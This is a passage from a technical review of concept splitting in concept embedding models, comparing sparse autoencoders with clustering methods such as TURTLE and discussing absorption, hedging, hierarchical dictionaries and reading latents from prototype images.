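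For concept splitting, these results suggest trying values of $k$ well below 16 but not starting with the smallest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE learned the right directions when they gradually lowered $k$ from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11. They also propose a measure that needs no labels, the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions, which was lowest near the correct $k$. It is uncertain how far these findings carry over, because even $k = 20$ is far below the 100 dimensions of their space. The nested SAE that Hill and colleagues use for two-level splitting instead has up to 544 active latents for the same 16 numbers.

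### Earlier methods for dividing a class

Researchers were clustering activations to find unlabelled concepts before SAEs became popular. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE, a method for finding the visual parts that make up a class. They took 50 images of an ImageNet class, cut each into segments at three levels of detail and ran every segment through an image classifier. They then grouped segments with similar activations using k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. For "police van", the groups included tyres and the police logo. Because ACE groups pieces of images, it suits parts and textures better than properties of a whole scene.

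Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, looked for hidden subclasses because a classifier can be accurate overall and still fail on a group that nobody labelled. They cite a chest x-ray model that was much worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the patients without one were those who most needed a diagnosis.

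Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, trains a classifier on the coarse labels, clusters the features of each class separately and then trains a new classifier to do as well as possible on its worst cluster. Across four image tasks, GEORGE reduced the error on the worst true subclass by 22% on average, compared with 51% for a method that was given the subclass labels. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, so they made more clusters than needed and filtered out the spurious ones.

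*CRAFT* (2022) describes how to split a discovered concept into sub-concepts when people can't tell what it means. Different concepts may blend together in a network's later layers because of neural collapse, so the method looks for the sub-concepts in an earlier layer. Concept splitting works only with the CEM's final concept embeddings. If those embeddings have lost a distinction, going back to the encoder's output would be a similar remedy.

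### Clustering in two embedding spaces

For their own clustering variant, Hill and colleagues use TURTLE, a method that Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024) introduced in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*. TURTLE looks for groups that simple linear classifiers can tell apart with a wide margin, meaning that few examples lie near a boundary. It does this in the embedding spaces of several models at once, so a grouping has to work in all of them to score well. In simplified form, it minimises

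$$\sum_{s}\sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(w_s\,\phi_s(x),\ \tau_\theta(x)\big)\;-\;\gamma\sum_{s}H\big(\bar{\tau}_{\theta_s}\big)$$

Here $\phi_s(x)$ is the embedding of example $x$ in space $s$, and $\tau_\theta(x)$ is TURTLE's current cluster assignment for it. The linear classifier $w_s$ is trained to predict that assignment, and $\mathcal{L}$ is its error. Training alternates between fitting the classifiers to the current assignment and changing the assignment to reduce their error.

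Without the last term, the best solution would be to put everything into one cluster, which any classifier can reproduce. The term, weighted by $\gamma$, prevents this because the entropy $H$ is zero for a single cluster. But $H$ is largest when all clusters are the same size, so the term also favours equal clusters. That suits the digits in MNIST-ADD, which are about equally common, but a sub-concept that covers 3% of the apples may be absorbed into a larger cluster.

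Gadetsky and colleagues report that TURTLE was more accurate than k-means on the same embeddings. On ImageNet it took less than five minutes, and its clusters agreed with the true classes for 72.9% of images. However, they had to specify the number of classes, 1,000, and nobody knows in advance how many sub-concepts "fruit" has.

Hill and colleagues train two CEMs on the same labels, one using CLIP and one using DINOv2. They keep the images on which both models agree that the concept is present, cluster them, and do the same for those on which both agree that it is absent. To choose the number of clusters, they run TURTLE for every number in a given range and keep the result with the highest average silhouette score. For a single example, that score is

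$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the example fits its cluster well, and a negative score means that it lies closer to a different one.

For the six apples in the earlier table, three clusters (red, green and yellow) have an average silhouette score of 0.46, counting the yellow apple as 0 because it is alone. If the yellow apple joins the red ones, the average rises to 0.66, so two clusters score better. The SAE with $k = 2$ could leave the yellow apple without a colour, but clustering has to assign every example to a cluster. Clustering also fails to mark the sliced apple as different from the other red ones, since an example can't belong to both a "red" cluster and a "sliced" cluster.

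### How the two compare

Hill and colleagues compared SAEs and clustering on several datasets, including SHAPES and a version of CUB. SHAPES consists of computer-drawn squares, circles, triangles and hexagons in four colours. Its coarse labels include "the shape is a polygon", and the exact shapes and colours are held back. In their version of CUB, the coarse labels record whether a part of the bird is light or dark, and the actual colours are held back.

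The table shows how well a HiCEM trained on the new labels predicted the matching held-back concepts (mean ROC-AUC) and how accurate it was on the main task. The values after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

| Dataset | ROC-AUC, clustering | ROC-AUC, SAE | Task accuracy, clustering | Task accuracy, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| SHAPES | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
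| CUB | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| PseudoKitchens | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

CUB is the only dataset where the difference in ROC-AUC is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The cause of that difference is unclear, because the clustering variant uses DINOv2 as well as CLIP, while the SAE variant uses only CLIP. DINOv2 may capture the colours of birds better, in which case an SAE trained on both sets of embeddings might improve too.

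Hill and colleagues also matched the two methods' results to the held-back labels differently. For SAEs, they matched each label to the latent that fit it best and kept the match only if its ROC-AUC was above 0.7. For clustering, they matched each cluster to the label that fit it best, however poor the fit. The SAE average therefore omits labels with no good latent, and the clustering average omits labels that were not the best fit for any cluster. The two averages may cover different concepts, so a difference of one or two hundredths means little. A fairer test would run both methods on the same embeddings and score them on the same labels.

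### Which one to use

The choice depends mainly on whether the sub-concepts can occur together. A digit can't be both 4 and 5, so exclusive clusters suit MNIST-ADD, and an SAE may wrongly mark both on one image. In PseudoKitchens, a fruit salad contains a random selection from five fruits, which allows 31 combinations. An SAE could represent all 31 with five latents, one per fruit. Clustering would need a group for each combination, or would have to sort images by their most prominent fruit. PseudoKitchens is also the only dataset in the table on which the SAE scores higher. That fits this explanation, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

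Clustering takes more computing than using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). To split all 32 coarse concepts in CUB and try every number of clusters from 2 to 10, TURTLE would have to run 576 times, nine times for each of 64 sets of embeddings. The SAE method would require training 64 SAEs. Clustering as Hill and colleagues do it also requires a second encoder and a second CEM.

Both methods can find the same sub-concept more than once. Hill and colleagues merge clusters that match the same label, such as "the first digit is 4". They count it as an advantage of SAEs that latents don't need merging, but this is because their matching keeps only the best latent for each held-back label. About 32 latents are active on each image, and there is only one first digit, so many latents probably respond to the same digit. Someone without held-back labels would have to sort through thousands of latents and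 decide which ones are duplicates.

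## Faults in the splits a sparse dictionary makes

Besides learning duplicate latents, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can divide a concept badly by learning a latent that misses examples it should cover, blends two concepts, or doesn't reappear when someone retrains the SAE. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where researchers can check a latent against simple facts such as a word's first letter. Hill and colleagues' scores don't measure these faults directly, so any account of how the faults affect a split of "fruit" or "apple" is partly inference.

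### One concept scattered over several latents

A large dictionary may have one latent for whole red apples, another for sliced ones and a third for red apples in a bowl, but none for red apples in general. SAE researchers call this feature splitting. Each narrow latent fits its own images more closely than a general one would, which lowers the reconstruction error.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a mild case of splitting in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's language model Gemma 2. Two latents responded to words beginning with "L", one to the lowercase letter and one to the capital. Both are easy to understand, so this split does little harm. Splitting matters more when it leaves no latent for the general category. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of "punctuation marks" splitting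 into commas, full stops and question marks.

To detect a split, Chanin and colleagues train a probe on a few latents, adding them one at a time, and count a split when an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of true examples a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct.) For red apples, this test requires a hand-labelled sample. Without labels, one can still find duplicate latents by comparing the images on which they are active. But latents for whole and sliced red apples may have no images in common, so someone has to look at both sets of images to see that the latents belong together.

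### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent is inactive on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent supplies its part of the reconstruction. Suppose a split of "fruit" gives one latent for apples and another for red apples. If "red apple" absorbs "apple", the "apple" latent is active on green and yellow apples but not on red ones. Every example that activates it is still an apple, so someone who looks only at those examples may never notice that red ones are missing.

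A sparsity penalty favours this outcome even when the SAE has enough latents for both concepts. The reason is visible in a calculation with two features, adapted here from Chanin and colleagues' proof. Let being an apple contribute $(1, 0)$ to the embedding and being a red one contribute a further $(0, 1)$. A green apple is then $(1, 0)$, a red apple is $(1, 1)$ and any other fruit is $(0, 0)$. For an embedding $(e_1, e_2)$, consider SAEs of the form

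$$z_1 = \max(0,\ e_1 - \delta e_2), \qquad z_2 = e_2, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{e}} = z_1\,(1, 0) + z_2\,(\delta, 1)$$

where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The first latent represents "apple" and the second "red apple".

| | Code for green apple | Code for red apple | Sum of values for red apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| $\delta = 0.5$ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 |
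| $\delta = 1$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

All three SAEs reconstruct both apples exactly. A common sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' values, which on average is

$$p_{\text{green}} + (2 - \delta)\,p_{\text{red}}$$

If 20% of the images show a green apple and 10% show a red one, this average falls from 0.4 without absorption to 0.3 with full absorption. The reconstruction error is zero throughout, so training can lower the total only by increasing $\delta$.

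Many SAEs fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1. The direction $(1, 1)$ then has to shrink, so the second latent's value rises to about 1.41. That is still less than 2, so absorption still reduces the penalty, though by less. Hill and colleagues use BatchTopK, which has no such penalty but limits the number of active latents. Under this rule, full absorption frees one active latent per red apple for the SAE to use elsewhere, while partial absorption frees none. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs that use the closely related TopK rule.

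Their clearest real case is a Gemma Scope latent that detects words starting with "S" with an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", but a latent for that specific word is active. The direction of the "short" latent is only about a fifth as well aligned with a probe for the letter, but its value is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount to the "starts with S" signal. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's answer about the first letter. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that pointed along the probe, switching it off had no significant effect.

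### How absorption shows

A probe can reveal a gap by detecting the general concept on examples where the latent is inactive. Chanin and colleagues count a case as absorption if the probe is right, every latent they identified for the letter is inactive, and one other latent aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. Measuring the effect on the answer works only in the earlier layers of a language model. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version of the measure that drops this step and calculates how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. That version would suit concept embeddings, given a probe for "apple".

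The absorbing latent need not be a finer version of the general concept. In an example from *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), only 56% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that activated one absorbing latent began with "s". The paper also found absorption spread across many latents, each responsible for about 1% of the general latent's misses. In a split of "fruit", a latent for "round and shiny" might therefore replace "apple" on some images while also responding to oranges. A search for only a "red apple" latent would miss this kind of absorption.

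Absorption can also be partial. In one of Chanin and colleagues' artificial datasets, the strength of the general feature varied slightly. When both features were present at full strength, the general latent's value was 0.22, compared with 1.00 when its feature appeared alone. Concept splitting would probably turn many such cases into complete gaps, because it sets every value below a fixed threshold to zero before creating labels.

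### What can absorb what in concept splitting

The labelled parent can't disappear in this way, because the CEM predicts "fruit" with a scoring function learned from labels, and no latent can switch that prediction off. A sub-concept such as "apple" can still disappear this way, since it and "red apple" are latents of the same SAE. This follows from how the method works, but Hill and colleagues did not measure it.

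If this happened, the training label for "apple" would be 0 on every red apple, and a HiCEM trained on it would learn "apple, but not a red one". The latent could still match a held-back label, because a latent that misses 30% of apples and is never active without an apple has a ROC-AUC of 0.85. Once someone has recognised both the "apple" and "red apple" latents, they can fix the label simply by counting "apple" as present whenever either is active.

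It is hard to predict how common absorption is in concept splitting. The dictionary is very large for a 16-number embedding, which should encourage absorption, but with 32 active latents, saving one has little benefit.

### Merged concepts

The SAE can also combine concepts that should have separate latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed with artificial data that this happens when the limit on active latents is too strict. It also happens when the dictionary has too few latents, an effect that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

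Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the apples in the earlier calculation. If 30% of images show a green apple and 10% a red one, a latent in the direction $(1, 0)$ leaves an average squared error of 0.10, because it captures none of the redness. The best single direction is about $(0.96, 0.29)$, which reduces the error to 0.07. The "apple" latent then contains some "red", and red apples activate it more strongly than green ones (1.25 against 0.96). The images that activate it most will therefore all be red apples, and people may mistake it for a "red apple" latent.

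Unlike absorption, hedging results from the reconstruction error and gets worse as the dictionary gets smaller. It also changes the encoder and the decoder in the same way, whereas absorption makes them differ. To detect it, Chanin and colleagues add 64 latents to a trained SAE, continue training and measure how far the old directions move along the new ones. A latent that had "red" mixed into it should lose that part once "red" has its own latent. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 and found some hedging at every size. Concept splitting uses 12,288 latents for 16 numbers, so it is unlikely to have too few latents and hedge as a result.

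A general latent can also replace several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays for an image that shows $k$ kinds of fruit. In their model, all fruits share one direction, and each kind adds its own direction with length $\alpha$. If every active latent costs $\lambda$, coding each fruit separately costs $k\lambda$. Using only a "fruit" latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$. The single latent is at least as cheap when

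$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For two fruits the threshold is $2\alpha^2$, and for five it is $1.25\alpha^2$. With one fruit, the general latent never replaces the specific one. An image of a fruit salad is therefore more likely to lose its specific latents than an image of a single apple. This fault shows up as a latent that is active on nearly every image with fruit and so only repeats the parent. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones. In 12 of 16 artificial settings, trained TopK SAEs switched between specific and general latents roughly where the formula predicted. In the other four, they kept a general latent alongside specific ones, a mixed solution the formula doesn't cover.

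### Latents that change from run to run

An SAE starts from random weights, and two runs on the same embeddings can give different latents. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, for this result. *Attribution-Guided Distillation* cites the same study for the finding that a single latent can often be approximated by a mixture of more basic "meta-latents". A latent for "red apple" might break down into "red" and "apple", so a latent is not necessarily the smallest meaningful unit.

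One possible cause is that some concepts have no natural boundaries. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that in the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, colours lie on a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness, and days of the week form a loop. The SAEs they trained covered such shapes with many overlapping latents, each responding to one patch of the shape.

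Different runs may give different latents because a surface can be covered with patches in many equally good ways. Apple skins, for example, range from green through yellow to deep red. One run might produce latents for "green", "yellow to orange" and "deep red", and another only "yellowish green" and "red". Both sets could reconstruct the embeddings equally well but would label a yellow apple with a red cheek differently. Bhalla and colleagues recommend interpreting such latents as a group. They identify groups by looking at which latents tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other.

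Changing the dictionary size can have a similar effect, since a larger dictionary often divides the same concept more finely. A direct check is to train several SAEs with different seeds and sizes, pair up their latents and compare the images on which each pair is active. A sub-concept that appears in only one SAE is a poor candidate for a new label. The closest evidence for concept splitting is that most of the held-back ingredient varieties in PseudoKitchens-2 had a matching latent in every run. That result does not cover the latents that matched no variety.

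### Building levels into the dictionary

Several remedies try to make general and specific latents work together. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct the embedding several times, using larger and larger parts of its dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{e}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. If "apple" is among the first 100 latents and "red apple" is not, then "apple" has to be active on red apples too, or the reconstruction from the first 100 will be poor. This discourages absorption, but the first 100 latents form a very small dictionary, so hedging increases. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues give the smaller parts less weight in the sum. A weight of 0.25 nearly cancelled the two faults in an artificial example with one general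 and three specific features. On Gemma 2, intermediate weights improved several scores but removed neither fault.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the levels into the network instead. Each upper latent has its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent is active:

$$\hat{\mathbf{e}} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \big( z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + U_j\,\text{SAE}_j(V_j\,\mathbf{e}) \big)$$

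The upper latent $j$ contributes its direction $\mathbf{d}_j$. The matrix $V_j$ reduces the input to a few numbers, the small SAE activates one sub-latent, and $U_j$ converts the result back. An extra term in the training error makes the upper latents reconstruct the input reasonably well on their own. A "red apple" sub-latent under "apple" can never be active without "apple", which rules out complete absorption between the two. But the value of "apple" can still shrink, and a different upper latent could represent red apples in its place.

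Muchane and colleagues trained this design on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2, run on Wikipedia text. It showed less absorption than an ordinary SAE on the first-letter test and had fewer duplicates across languages. For matching English and French sentences, the sets of eight strongest latents differed by 8.4 on average, against 9.8 for the ordinary SAE, where 16 would mean no overlap. Their evidence that the levels are meaningful is mainly examples, such as a "marriage" latent with sub-latents for "divorce" and "engagement".

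*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) uses a known concept hierarchy and builds the dictionary from differences between each concept and its parent. "Red apple" becomes the sum of "fruit", "apple minus fruit" and "red apple minus apple", and the algorithm looks for a complete path of this kind. With ordinary concept directions, the sparsest description of a red apple would be "red apple" alone. The method needs a list of the finer concepts, so it is better suited to known varieties than to finding unknown ones.

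### What a hierarchy should satisfy

Grandien and colleagues compared these designs by a common standard. They set out seven requirements for a hierarchy in which a parent latent $p$ has more specific children $c$:

- **Interpretability:** every latent stands for something a person can understand.
- **Hierarchical abstractness:** children are more specific than their parents.
- **Sibling similarity:** children of the same parent resemble each other.
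- **Activation implication:** whenever a child is active, so is its parent.
- **Activation dominance:** when both are active, the parent's value is usually at least as large as the child's.
- **Frequent refinement:** an active parent often comes with an active child.
- **Conditional correlation:** the parent's value rises with the values of its children.

For three of these, with $a(x)$ as a latent's value on image $x$, the scores are

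$$s_{\text{ai}} = P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$$
$$s_{\text{ad}} = P(a_p \geq a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$$
$$s_{\text{cc}} = \rho\big(a_p,\ \max_{c} a_c\big)$$

The last is a rank correlation $\rho$ over the images on which at least one child is active. Suppose "apple" has the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three red apples, and its only child, "red apple", has 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The implication score is 1 because "apple" is always active. Dominance is 2/3, and the correlation is −1. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. The two-feature calculation gives the same result for $\delta = 0.5$ if some apples are redder than others, since the value of "apple" then falls with redness.

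Six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 latents, were trained on CLIP embeddings of captioned web images. One type has an explicit two-level design, which provides its own hierarchy. For the others, a parent was linked to a child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the child's activations, weighted by strength, and links that looked like noise were then removed. The table gives averages over three runs.

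| Type | What is special about it | Latents in the hierarchy | Greatest depth | Latents at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | No built-in levels | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | Separate groups with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | Reconstructs from growing parts of the dictionary | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | Reconstructs with growing numbers of active latents | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
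| MP-SAE | Adds one latent at a time to explain what is left | 0 | – | – |
| Explicit two-level SAE | Small dictionary under each upper latent | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies have two levels in practice. Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity goes deeper, and some of that depth is repetition. From the second level down, a latent and its most similar sibling shared nearly half of the images on which either was active, compared with 7% at the first level.

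Even the plain TopK SAE had sensible parents and children, but their values were inconsistent. The Matryoshka designs did better, especially the one with nested sparsity. Soft absorption remained in all of the hierarchies. The average correlation was positive, but every type had many parents with a negative correlation. The 90% rule also excludes pairs in which the parent is often inactive, so the comparison leaves out the worst cases of complete absorption.

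Links based on shared activity can also be wrong. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a supposed child that was active only on examples unrelated to its parent's concept, where the parent had very low values. The paper therefore adds a second condition, based on reconstruction. The dominance requirement has exceptions too. An image of an egg may give strong evidence for "egg" and weaker evidence for "chicken", so Grandien and colleagues apply the requirement to averages and not to every image.

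They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent levels could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

### Splitting a concept at two levels

Multi-Level Concept Splitting, the method in Hill and colleagues' *Digging Deeper*, adapts Muchane and colleagues' design to concept embeddings. It uses 4,096 upper latents, each with 512 sub-latents. Each embedding activates 32 upper latents, and each of those activates up to 16 of its sub-latents. Hill and colleagues describe only the ordinary reconstruction error, without the extra term for the upper level. An upper latent could therefore serve mostly as a switch for its sub-latents, with little meaning of its own.

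On PseudoKitchens-2, the retrained model's mean ROC-AUC was 0.80 for ingredients such as apples and 0.79 for varieties such as red apples. One-level splitting also scored 0.80 for ingredients, so adding a second level did not make them harder to predict. On the other four datasets, the two-level method scored between 0.03 below and 0.01 above the one-level method, but those datasets had no labels for a second level.

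The scores describe the retrained model's predictions and include only sub-concepts that matched a held-back label. There are about 2.1 million sub-latents, and only five of the twelve recipes contain fruit, so the SAE for "contains fruit" has roughly 500 sub-latents for every training image. With so many candidates, some good matches could arise by chance.

### Do the two-level results conflict?

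Grandien and colleagues judge the explicit two-level design much less favourably. They measure how coherent a latent is by the average similarity of the images that activate it, and expect children to be more coherent than their parents. This holds for 94% of links in ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, but for almost none in the two-level SAE. One parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to it, and the images that most strongly activated one of those children had nothing obvious in common.

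| | Muchane and colleagues | Grandien and colleagues | Hill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Wikipedia text | Captioned web images | Rendered kitchens |
| Vectors | Gemma 2 activations | CLIP embeddings, 768 numbers | Concept embeddings, 16 numbers |
| Upper latents | About 8,000 or 16,000 in the examples | 361 | 4,096 |
| Sub-latents under each | 16 in the examples | 16 | 512 |
| Sub-latents active under each active upper latent | 1 | 1 | Up to 16 |
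| Evidence for meaningful sub-latents | Examples with strong activations | Coherence of all 5,776 | Matches to held-back labels |

Much of the difference could come from the measures alone. Muchane and colleagues show examples where the sub-latents are strongly active, Hill and colleagues score the best matches, and Grandien and colleagues average over every sub-latent. A dictionary with a few good sub-latents and thousands of meaningless ones would do well on the first two measures and badly on the third.

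The size of the upper level may also matter. To keep the total number of latents equal across designs, Grandien and colleagues used only 361 upper latents, with 32 active at a time. An average upper latent was therefore active on about 9% of all images, far too many for a concept as narrow as "apple". With 16,000 upper latents the figure is 0.2%, and with Hill and colleagues' 4,096 it is 0.8%. Such a small upper level is also prone to hedging, and the children of a blurred parent are unlikely to be clear refinements. Grandien and colleagues didn't vary the number of upper latents, so their result may not apply to larger versions of the design.

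The findings are therefore compatible, but which one is more relevant depends on whether someone has labels. A person with labels for apple varieties can search the dictionary for sub-latents that fit and ignore the rest, but without labels they have to choose among all the sub-latents, so Grandien and colleagues' average is the better guide. Measuring the coherence of every sub-latent in the PseudoKitchens-2 dictionaries, matched or not, would show how many are worth examining.

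## Reading a sub-concept from its strongest examples

A latent starts out with a number and no name. To work out what it might mean, Hill and colleagues look at its prototypes, the training examples that activate it strongly. For a latent from the splitting of "contains fruit", the procedure is short:

1. Sort the training images by the latent's value.
2. Show the top few, say 16, to a person.
3. Ask what these images share that other images of fruit lack.
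4. Write the answer down, for example "red apple".

The answer is only a guess. Hill and colleagues write that prototypes let experts assign "potential semantics" to a sub-concept.

The paper on concept splitting cites three earlier works that interpret concepts in a similar way. The self-explaining neural networks of Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola (2018) learn concepts along with the task, so nobody knows in advance what those concepts mean. Yeh and colleagues (2020) looked for "complete" sets of concepts, which are sufficient to reproduce a model's predictions. TabCBM (2023), co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, applies concept-based models to tabular data, where a prototype is a row instead of an image.

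Researchers now also interpret SAE latents from their strongest examples. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) takes a latent of an image SAE to be strongly associated with a concept if that concept recurs among the images that activate the latent most. But the latent may also be active on many images that look nothing like the top ones.

### The case for real examples

Sorting 10,000 images by a latent's stored values takes almost no time. Prototypes also don't require a list of possible names. Automatic naming usually picks from a fixed vocabulary, but a person looking at the images can come up with a name like "apple with a bite taken out".

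The main alternative for image networks is feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts it to activate a unit as strongly as possible. A unit here is one of the network's own channels, not an SAE latent. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared these synthetic images with photographs in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as examples and 82% with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. People with no experience of neural networks did about as well as experts.

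Synthetic images can also be manipulated. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) gave an image classifier a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic visualisation. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs could then have a visualisation that looks like a donut. They rearranged the visualisations of the whole last layer this way, and the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found that unmodified networks process visualisations and photographs largely along different paths.

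The circuit works by distinguishing the two kinds of image, so the same trick would fail on prototypes that are real photographs. But a developer who knew which real images an auditor would rank could perhaps still mislead the auditor by training the model to respond differently to only the top few. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this.

At a minute per latent, reading the prototypes for all 12,288 latents in one SAE's dictionary would take about 205 hours, and each parent concept has two SAEs.

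### Which images to show

Hill and colleagues illustrate a discovered sub-concept, "the top digit is 6", with 16 images chosen at random from all the training images that received the label, rather than with its strongest examples. Weak activations are therefore as likely to appear as strong ones. A random sample suits concept splitting better because the method gives the label 1 to every image on which the latent is active.

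An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a latent from the "contains fruit" split is active on 600 training images. The table sorts these images by the latent's value and divides them into four bands of 150.

| Band | Red apple | Only other apples | No apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 140 | 8 | 2 |
| Second | 44 | 70 | 36 |
| Third | 12 | 60 | 78 |
| Weakest | 4 | 42 | 104 |
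| All active images | 200 | 180 | 220 |

Suppose a latent's top 16 images all show red apples, but only a third of all its active images do. If the latent is named "red apple" based on the top 16, its labels would train a HiCEM to treat 400 images without a red apple as having that sub-concept.

A random sample of 16 active images would contain about five red apples. The chance that all 16 would show red apples is less than one in 43 million. Taking four images from each band would also give about five red apples, but it would show which bands they fall in. Nearly all of the first four images would have one, about one of the next four would, and the rest would have hardly any. Someone who sees this could raise the latent's threshold so that only the strongest band counts as active. The new label would be right for 93% of its images, but it would miss 60 of the 200 red apples in the table.

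Hedging could cause a milder version of this pattern, since it can make an "apple" latent respond most strongly to red apples.

Sampling by band is already common for language models. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), for example, the model that writes the explanations receives 40 active examples, four from each of ten bands.

The size of the sample limits what it can establish. If all 16 images in a random sample fit a name, the true share that fit could still be as low as 83% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 60 images and no misfits, the lower limit rises to 95%. Very rare latents don't need sampling, because a person can look at every active image.

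To find gaps such as those left by absorption, people need to see images on which the latent is inactive, because these gaps don't show up in images on which it is active, however many people see.

Borowski and colleagues found that inactive examples generally help. Participants were right 73% of the time when they saw only the strongest photograph, and 91% of the time when they saw the nine strongest and the nine weakest. Three participants said the weakest images were important to their decisions. But the weakest images for a "red apple" unit might show a motorway or a fish, which rules out only very broad meanings, while a near miss such as a green apple rules out more.

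### Five names for the same images

Suppose that the 16 strongest images all show a red apple on a wooden board. They fit "red apple", but they fit "apple", "red object", "fruit" and "apple on a wooden board" equally well. Adding more images of the same kind wouldn't help, because each would fit all five names. Three different images could separate them:

| Test image | "Red apple" | "Apple" | "Red object" | "Fruit" | "Apple on a wooden board" |
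|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple on a steel worktop | active | active | active | active | inactive |
| Green apple on a wooden board | inactive | active | inactive | active | active |
| Pear beside a red saucepan | inactive | inactive | active | active | inactive |

Each name implies a different pattern, so the latent's actual response can match only one of them. Using several images of each kind would be better because real latents are noisy.

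All three images have to contain fruit, because images without fruit automatically get the label 0. A red saucepan on its own would get a 0, which would seem to rule out "red object" without testing it.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) uses a similar idea to test how well people understand a unit. Participants see two altered versions of an image and choose the one that activates the unit more. General familiarity with the top images helps little, because participants need to know which part of the image matters.

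SAEs do learn latents that depend on context, as "apple on a wooden board" does. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two latents of a small language model's SAE with similar directions and similar effects on the model's output. One was active mainly on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. If "fruit" were split this way, one latent could respond to red apples on boards and another to red apples in bowls, and "red apple" would be too broad a label for either.

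### From strong examples to weaker ones

Borowski and colleagues wanted to know the best performance that examples could support, so they tested people on photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. The 92% is therefore close to an upper limit. They didn't test whether someone who has studied the strongest examples can also predict how the unit responds to weaker ones.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) addressed that question. They first gave crowdworkers the same kind of task for 767 units from nine image models. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, and newer and larger models were no easier to interpret than one from almost a decade earlier.

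For two of the models, the researchers then made the task harder by taking the strong test image from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. They kept the example images the same. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people had found easy to predict at the extremes were not necessarily easy to predict at these lower activations.

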